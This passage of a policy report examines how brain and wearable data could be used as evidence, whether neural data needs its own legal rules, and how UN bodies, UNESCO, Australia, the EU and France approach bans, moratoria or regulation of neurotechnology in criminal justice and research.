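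Montana's approach is a good model for other countries because it doesn't depend on the company's willingness to fight for its customers. Police could still get the recording if they had good evidence against the man, and the recording would be no more reliable.

### What the recording could prove in court

American prosecutors have already used data from other devices on or in the body. In Connecticut, Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife, but her Fitbit recorded movement roughly an hour after the time he gave. A jury convicted him of murder in 2022. In Ohio, police obtained a warrant for data from Ross Compton's pacemaker after he described escaping from a fire at his home. A cardiologist thought the data didn't fit his story. A judge allowed the evidence in 2017, but Compton died before his trial.

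In both cases, the data helped investigators check an account of what someone's body was doing at a particular time. A sleep headband could do the same. If the man says he slept until seven and the recording shows him awake and moving at two, investigators have reason to question his account. The recording could also support a true alibi. But he may have been awake because the baby was crying, and the recording won't show what he was thinking about.

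A prosecutor might also want to show the jury that the defendant's stress score rose at the time of the killing. This would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how often the score is wrong or how often it rises on an ordinary night. A court should apply the same tests of scientific reliability to the score as to a brain scan, but the right against self-incrimination would probably not keep out a recording that already existed.

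The defence would also want to know who was wearing the headband, since the man's wife may have borrowed it, and whether the company had changed its formula since that night. An expert would need the raw signal to check for a clenched jaw. Good privacy practice can hurt the customer here, because the defence has nothing to examine if the company keeps only the scores. The app could avoid this problem by storing the raw recording on the man's phone, which American police generally need a warrant to search too.

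Civil courts may see this evidence sooner. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a court that subpoenas focus-tracking records in a custody dispute. One parent's lawyer could then present months of the other parent's poor scores as a sign of mental instability. Makers typically state in their terms that their products aren't medically accurate, which would help the other parent's lawyer, but the firm found no major company that explicitly forbids using the results for such serious decisions.

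### Do neural data need their own rules?

Guterres calls neural data "uniquely sensitive". One argument for this view is that neural data needs stricter protection than a diary because people can't choose which signals reach an electrode. Colorado's lawmakers similarly found that collecting neural data always involves some involuntary disclosure, and that people who consent may not know what they are revealing.

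A recording may also become more revealing after the customer hands it over. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked KFF Health News what a company could read in today's data five years from now. That possibility is a strong reason to limit how long companies keep recordings. But better software can't recover information that the electrodes never picked up, so four sensors on the forehead will never produce the recordings that surgeons get from inside the skull.

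The word "uniquely" is harder to defend. UN News (2025) reported that headbands, watches and earpieces that track heart rate and sleep can also give deep insights into people's thoughts and emotions. Heart rate probably indicates stress at least as well as a cheap EEG headset does, although neither can easily distinguish fear from excitement. Heart rate can also reveal illness, and people can't control it well.

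Eye movements show what holds a person's attention, which may include interests they would rather not admit. Researchers have also used eye trackers for concealed information tests, because people tend to look at familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones. A virtual reality headset that tracks the eyes could therefore raise much the same problem as the EEG gaming headset.

Location records can reveal a great deal about someone's fears, beliefs and desires without measuring the body, for example by showing regular visits to a cancer clinic, a mosque or a lover's flat. Search history is often more revealing. If a suspect searched "how long does arsenic take to work" a week before a poisoning, a prosecutor would learn far more about his intentions from that search than from any consumer headset on sale today.

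So consumer EEG isn't uniquely sensitive at present. Neural data may still deserve special treatment, because it includes recordings from implants, which can already pick up some inner speech. The law's poor protection of other data, such as search history, also doesn't justify protecting brain recordings equally poorly.

The practical argument against a separate rule is that companies can get around it. California's definition excludes anything that a company infers from "nonneural information". A company whose app estimates stress from EEG could therefore avoid the neural data rule by replacing the electrodes with a pulse sensor, even if the app shows the customer the same score. Other privacy rules may cover the pulse data, but the app reveals the same private information either way. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the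 States* reports that some recent proposals include information derived from behaviour while others exclude it.

The Neurorights Foundation wants states to exclude data from other sensors. It argues that such data are "much less sensitive", which the examples above make doubtful. It has a better political argument, which is that a narrow law is more likely to pass and so protect people. All four states that had passed laws by then had considered and rejected the broader approach, and companies with a stake in each type of sensor data are ready to oppose new limits.

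A rule about mental states in general could also be too broad. A streaming service that recommends sad films is guessing its customer's mood, and few people would want it to ask for consent each time. Lawmakers could avoid this by regulating particular uses. California's AB 1883, as the Russian news site APN described it in August 2026, would stop employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict workers' emotions, whether the tool relied on a camera or a brain sensor. The bill would separately restrict the collection of neural data.

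The same combination would work for police access to this data. Lawmakers could require a warrant for raw brain recordings and for any company's estimate of a person's mental state, whichever sensor it came from. A stress score from a watch would then have the same protection as one from a headband.

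## From recommendations to binding rules

Guterres can ask states to ban coercive brain tests, but he can't require them to. A ban becomes binding only when a parliament passes it, states join a treaty that contains it, or a court decides that existing law already includes it. His report could contribute to any of these, as could the work of UNESCO, the Human Rights Council and several national bodies, though these bodies don't all want the same thing.

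### What force the report has

Even if the General Assembly endorsed all ten of Guterres's recommendations, its resolution would still be advice, because the Assembly can't make law for its members. Such advice sometimes later becomes law. The Assembly adopted a declaration against torture in 1975 and, nine years later, the Convention against Torture, which binds every state that joins it. A treaty on neurotechnology would probably take at least as long, since few governments have had to deal with brain tests.

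Interpreting an existing treaty is quicker than negotiating a new one. The Human Rights Committee could publish a commentary explaining that the Covenant forbids forced brain tests. States may disagree with the Committee, but in 2010 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, said that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's reading of the Covenant. The Committee could draw on Guterres's arguments.

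A national court can act without waiting for either. The polygraph guidelines of India's human rights commission were only advice until the Supreme Court ordered police to follow them in 2010. A judge deciding whether a prisoner really agreed to an EEG could adopt Guterres's demand for an independent lawyer in the same way. American judges rarely rely on UN reports, so he will probably have less influence in the United States.

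His 2024 report had modest effects. In April 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 58/6, also titled *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*. Only one sentence in it refers to his remarks on criminal justice, noting that the potential use of neurotechnology there "also raises concerns". The resolution helped keep the subject on the UN's agenda, but it didn't change what any police force may do.

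### The Assembly's response in 2026

The Third Committee's session ran from 1 October to 20 November. In its briefing *UNGA81* (2026), ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, expected about 47 resolutions and discussions with 88 experts, officials and UN bodies. A report on brain tests competed for attention with reprisals against activists, disputes over gender equality and the UN's shortage of money.

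The Assembly adopted resolutions on human rights in the administration of justice in December 2022 and December 2024, so another in December 2026 would fit the pattern. Public coverage of the session doesn't show whether governments proposed one, or what it would say about neurotechnology. Any resolution the Committee adopted in November still needs the full Assembly's approval in December, as IANS's *UN committee adopts North Korean human rights resolution for 22nd year* (2026) explains for the North Korea resolution.

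A new resolution that merely "took note" of Guterres's report would commit governments to nothing. If governments instead called on all states to prohibit forced brain tests, no court could enforce the resolution, but campaigners and defence lawyers could quote it to any government that had supported it.

The stronger wording would also be harder to agree on. The 2024 draft resolution listed 28 sponsors, including Austria, Brazil, Canada and South Korea. India, where police use of brain tests is best documented, was not among them. Asking for a report commits a government to almost nothing, but India might well object to a resolution that appeared to condemn BEOS.

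### Other international standards

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* traces the work to 2019, and the UNESCO first draft records that member states formally asked for a text in November 2023. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* gives two of the reasons for acting: investment in neurotechnology companies grew by 700% between 2014 and 2021, and the technology remained largely unregulated outside medicine.

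UNESCO's Recommendation covers much more than the justice system. It advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, because their brains are still developing, and warns against employers using it to monitor productivity.

UNESCO's Recommendation isn't binding either, but the agency's constitution requires member states to submit each recommendation to their national authorities within a year and report on what they have done about it. A government can do both and still change nothing, but officials have to consider the text and give an account of it, which nobody has to do with a Secretary-General's report.

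The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, has moved slowly towards its own standards. In resolution 51/3, the Council described the effects of neurotechnology on human rights as "not fully understood" and asked its Advisory Committee for a study (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). After receiving the study, it requested guidelines in resolution 58/6 on how existing human rights apply to neurotechnology at every stage, from design to use. It told the Advisory Committee to consult everyone with an interest and to take UNESCO's work into account.

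The Council adopted resolution 58/6 without a vote, which was easier because the text prohibits nothing. The guidelines are due at its sixty-fourth session and should arrive in early 2027, since the sixty-third session ran until 7 October 2026 (UN Human Rights Council, *63rd session of the Human Rights Council*, 2026). They could be firmer than the resolution, because the Advisory Committee has already suggested that states consider a moratorium or ban on risky uses of neurotechnology in policing. ISHR warns that underfunding is hampering the UN's human rights work, which could delay the guidelines.

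INTERPOL, which helps national police forces cooperate, joined the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) to assess neurotechnology in law enforcement and criminal justice. They invited submissions until 10 November 2025 and planned to present the final version at the UN crime congress scheduled for April 2026 in Abu Dhabi. INTERPOL said the project aimed to explore "opportunities for the responsible use of neurotechnology in law enforcement" and judge whether society is ready to benefit from it.

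INTERPOL and UNODC set out to ask how police could use the technology well, whereas Guterres asks what police should never be able to do to someone who refuses. The two approaches can lead to the same answer, since INTERPOL and UNODC also promised to examine misuse and legal problems, and a careful assessment of BEOS ought to advise against it. But a detective is more likely to read guidance with INTERPOL's name on it than a report to the General Assembly, so the guidance could have more effect on daily practice.

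| Text | Scope | Legal force | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's report (2026) | Justice system, plus neural data in general | Advice | Ban coercive use, and require strict consent for the rest |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2025) | All uses | Advice, but states must report on it | Ethical limits, with extra protection for children and workers |
| Resolution 58/6 (2025) | All uses | Advice | Apply existing rights and write guidelines |
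| INTERPOL and UNODC assessment (as planned in 2025) | Police and criminal justice | Advice | Responsible use with safeguards |

### Proposals and laws in Australia and Europe

The Australian Human Rights Commission wants a moratorium on neurotechnology in criminal justice until the Australian Law Reform Commission has held an inquiry. The Human Rights Commission is independent, but the government can ignore its advice. The government would also control the timing, because the Law Reform Commission starts an inquiry when the Attorney-General asks for one.

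The Commission proposes a lasting ban on neurotechnology for employers but only a temporary one for the police. According to Disability Insider (2025), it recommends that the workplace ban allow exceptions only for the most serious safety risks in high-risk industries. A mining company might qualify if it wanted to detect drowsy truck drivers. One possible reason for treating the police less strictly is that a brain test might help free an innocent person, whereas measuring workers' focus mostly benefits their employer. The Commission also wants to create a specialist safety agency and prohibit neuromarketing, in which companies or political campaigns use brain data to make their messages more persuasive.

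The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, but it applies only when a system uses AI. Three of its rules matter here:

- *Predicting crime.* The Act bans AI systems that estimate a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. A tool that combined a brain scan with the person's criminal record might escape the ban, and most neuroprediction models do combine brain data with other risk factors.
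- *Reading emotions.* It bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban doesn't extend to police interviews.
- *Detecting lies.* It classes AI "polygraphs or similar tools" for police as high-risk. Their makers would have to manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight, but they could sell them.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. They don't authorise police to test anyone by force; national law and human rights treaties still govern forced testing. But the EU has chosen to regulate lie detection products, and a P300 test that uses simple software might not count as AI.

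French law is closer to what Guterres wants. Since 2011, France's Civil Code has limited brain imaging to medicine, scientific research and expert reports for courts, and has required the person's written consent, which they can withdraw at any time. In 2021, parliament excluded functional imaging from the expert reports. A French court can therefore consider a scan that shows a brain injury, but not an fMRI lie test, even if the defendant offers one. The rule clearly covers fMRI, but it's less clear whether EEG counts as imaging, which is a drawback of writing a law around a type of machine.

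The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, thinks rules about individuals' data aren't enough. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, published in September 2026, it discusses what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures, meaning the devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices that companies use to collect and reuse brain data. Suppose a woman tells a headset company to delete her recordings. The company complies but keeps the AI model it trained on them, then licenses the model to a firm that sells interrogation software. A law that protects only her recordings would no longer apply, because they have been deleted.

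The group also wants rules to be proportionate to what the technology can do now and may plausibly do later. By that standard, rules on recognition tests should come first, because police already use these tests. A ban on extracting private thoughts from unwilling people is less urgent, but it wouldn't deprive anyone of a useful tool, because the technology doesn't work yet.

### A ban, a moratorium or case-by-case regulation

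If a police force wanted to buy an EEG recognition test and use it on suspects who refuse to talk, a ban would prevent this permanently. A moratorium would make the force wait, perhaps for years. Case-by-case regulation would let it apply for approval, which it might get if the test were accurate enough and a judge agreed.

One argument for a ban is that a more accurate machine only makes it easier to violate the rights of a suspect who stays silent. A ban is also simple enough for police officers to follow and duty lawyers to cite. Indian police and courts have repeatedly broken or forgotten a fairly clear rule since 2010, and they would probably do worse with one that required them to weigh error rates against the seriousness of the crime.

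A ban's drawbacks depend on how lawmakers define its scope. Guterres's definition of neurotechnology includes ordinary medical devices, so a ban on every compulsory use in the justice system could have odd results. For example, a defendant might offer a brain scan to show that an injury made him unfit for trial. If the prosecution suspected that the scan was old or misleading and asked for a new one, he could refuse, and the ban would prevent the judge from ordering it. The judge could still refuse to consider the original scan unless an independent doctor examined the defendant, which seems fair and doesn't force him into a scanner. Lawmakers should explicitly allow this.

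A moratorium makes more sense when people disagree mainly about facts. In 2022 the Human Rights Council said the technology's effects were poorly understood, and it used similar language in 2025. Police in most countries don't use brain tests, so they would lose little by waiting. If they started now, a government that later banned the tests would have to take away equipment that officers had bought and built into their work. A moratorium is also easier to pass, because politicians who disagree about the final answer can agree to postpone it.

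The weakness of the Australian proposal is that its moratorium lasts only until an inquiry takes place. Read literally, this would let police start testing the day after the inquiry finished, even if parliament hadn't acted on the findings. The moratorium should last until parliament passes a law. It should also exempt studies of volunteers, because without them the country would learn nothing new in the meantime. Waiting helps with the error rates, but no experiment can settle the moral question of whether the state may force someone to reveal a memory.

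Supporters of case-by-case regulation point out that "neurotechnology in justice" covers uses as different as a scan of an injured cyclist's brain, a prisoner's epilepsy test and BEOS, and that a single rule will be too strict for some of them or too lax for others. The Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies Impacts on Civil Criminal Justice Systems* (2026) supports this view. It describes neurotechnologies as "valuable tools for enhancing accuracy and fairness in legal proceedings", provided that states pay attention to scientific validity, ethics and constitutional safeguards. Regulation can also respond to new evidence. If researchers developed a recognition test that almost never flagged innocent people, a regulator could let defendants use it without waiting for parliament to repeal a ban.

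This approach depends on a competent regulator that is hard to pressure. India's BEOS committee was not well placed to finish its work and could not stop the police from ignoring it. Exceptions made for terrorism also tend to spread to ordinary crime.

The three options suit different uses, and a country could combine them. A ban suits compulsory tests and compulsory stimulation, because the main objections would remain however much the technology improved. A moratorium suits recognition tests that prosecutors want to offer with a suspect's consent, because the doubts are largely about accuracy and pressure, which researchers can study. Scans for injury and illness need only the ordinary rules on expert evidence. Guterres's list is fairly close to this, but he doesn't say what police should do while they wait for independent validation.

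### Medical research and the industry

Some doctors and researchers worry that rules aimed at police and technology companies will slow work on paralysis, epilepsy or depression. Joseph Fins, a doctor and medical ethicist who studies severe brain injuries, warned in 2022 that Chile's constitutional reform could have unintended consequences for the patients who most need new treatments. Many of them can't consent, so a rule that always requires the person's own explicit consent would exclude them from research.

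A ban on forced brain tests in police stations has almost no effect on medical research. UN News notes that hospitals already have strict rules, and trials of speech implants do not depend on police interrogations. France has allowed brain imaging for medical research while restricting it in court, which suggests that lawmakers can regulate the two uses separately.

Guterres's recommendations on neural data are more of a problem, because he wants limits on storage, reuse and sharing wherever the data comes from. Brain decoding improves partly because researchers reuse each other's recordings. A laboratory that had to ask every volunteer again before each new analysis would lose the recordings of those who had moved or died. Strict limits on sharing could also hinder the independent validation he demands. Outside researchers might never have found the word-length shortcut in a well-known decoder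 if no laboratory had shared its data.

In 2024 a research compliance officer at the University of Denver told Colorado senators that their neural data bill would put private universities at a disadvantage, because the state's privacy law exempted public ones. This was a fair complaint about a badly drawn exemption, since volunteers' neural data is equally sensitive at both, but it isn't an argument against protecting the data.

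Lawmakers could exempt research that an independent ethics committee has approved. The approval matters because companies also describe their work as research, as Emotiv did in Chile. The European Union's data protection law offers a precedent, since it lets scientists process sensitive data under special safeguards.

Companies have more mixed interests. Makers of medical implants sell to hospitals and would lose nothing if police were banned from using their products on suspects. The few sellers of forensic brain tests would lose customers. Makers of consumer headsets, and the large technology companies that may join them, care mostly about the limits on data. The industry group TechNet, whose members include Apple and Meta, successfully pushed for the wording that confines Colorado's law to brain data used to identify people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise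 Guterres, suggests a forum in which regulators, companies, users and scientists would discuss the rules. That could catch technical mistakes early, but it would also give companies another chance to ask for gaps like the one in Colorado's law.

Australia's human rights commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, argues that protecting human rights helps the technology. According to The Lawyer Mag's *Report wants neurotechnology development to respect human rights*, she said that only by putting human dignity first "can we unlock the full potential of neurotechnology". Her claim is plausible, though similar claims that officials often make about regulation aren't always true. A man with a criminal record, for example, may refuse to join an implant trial if he thinks detectives could later obtain the recordings.

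American health research already has a remedy for that fear. Most research funding from the National Institutes of Health automatically comes with a Certificate of Confidentiality, which bars scientists from handing over identifiable data about a volunteer in a legal proceeding unless the volunteer agrees. Other countries could give the same protection to brain recordings from any approved study. Researchers could still share the data with each other, but police couldn't get it with a warrant.
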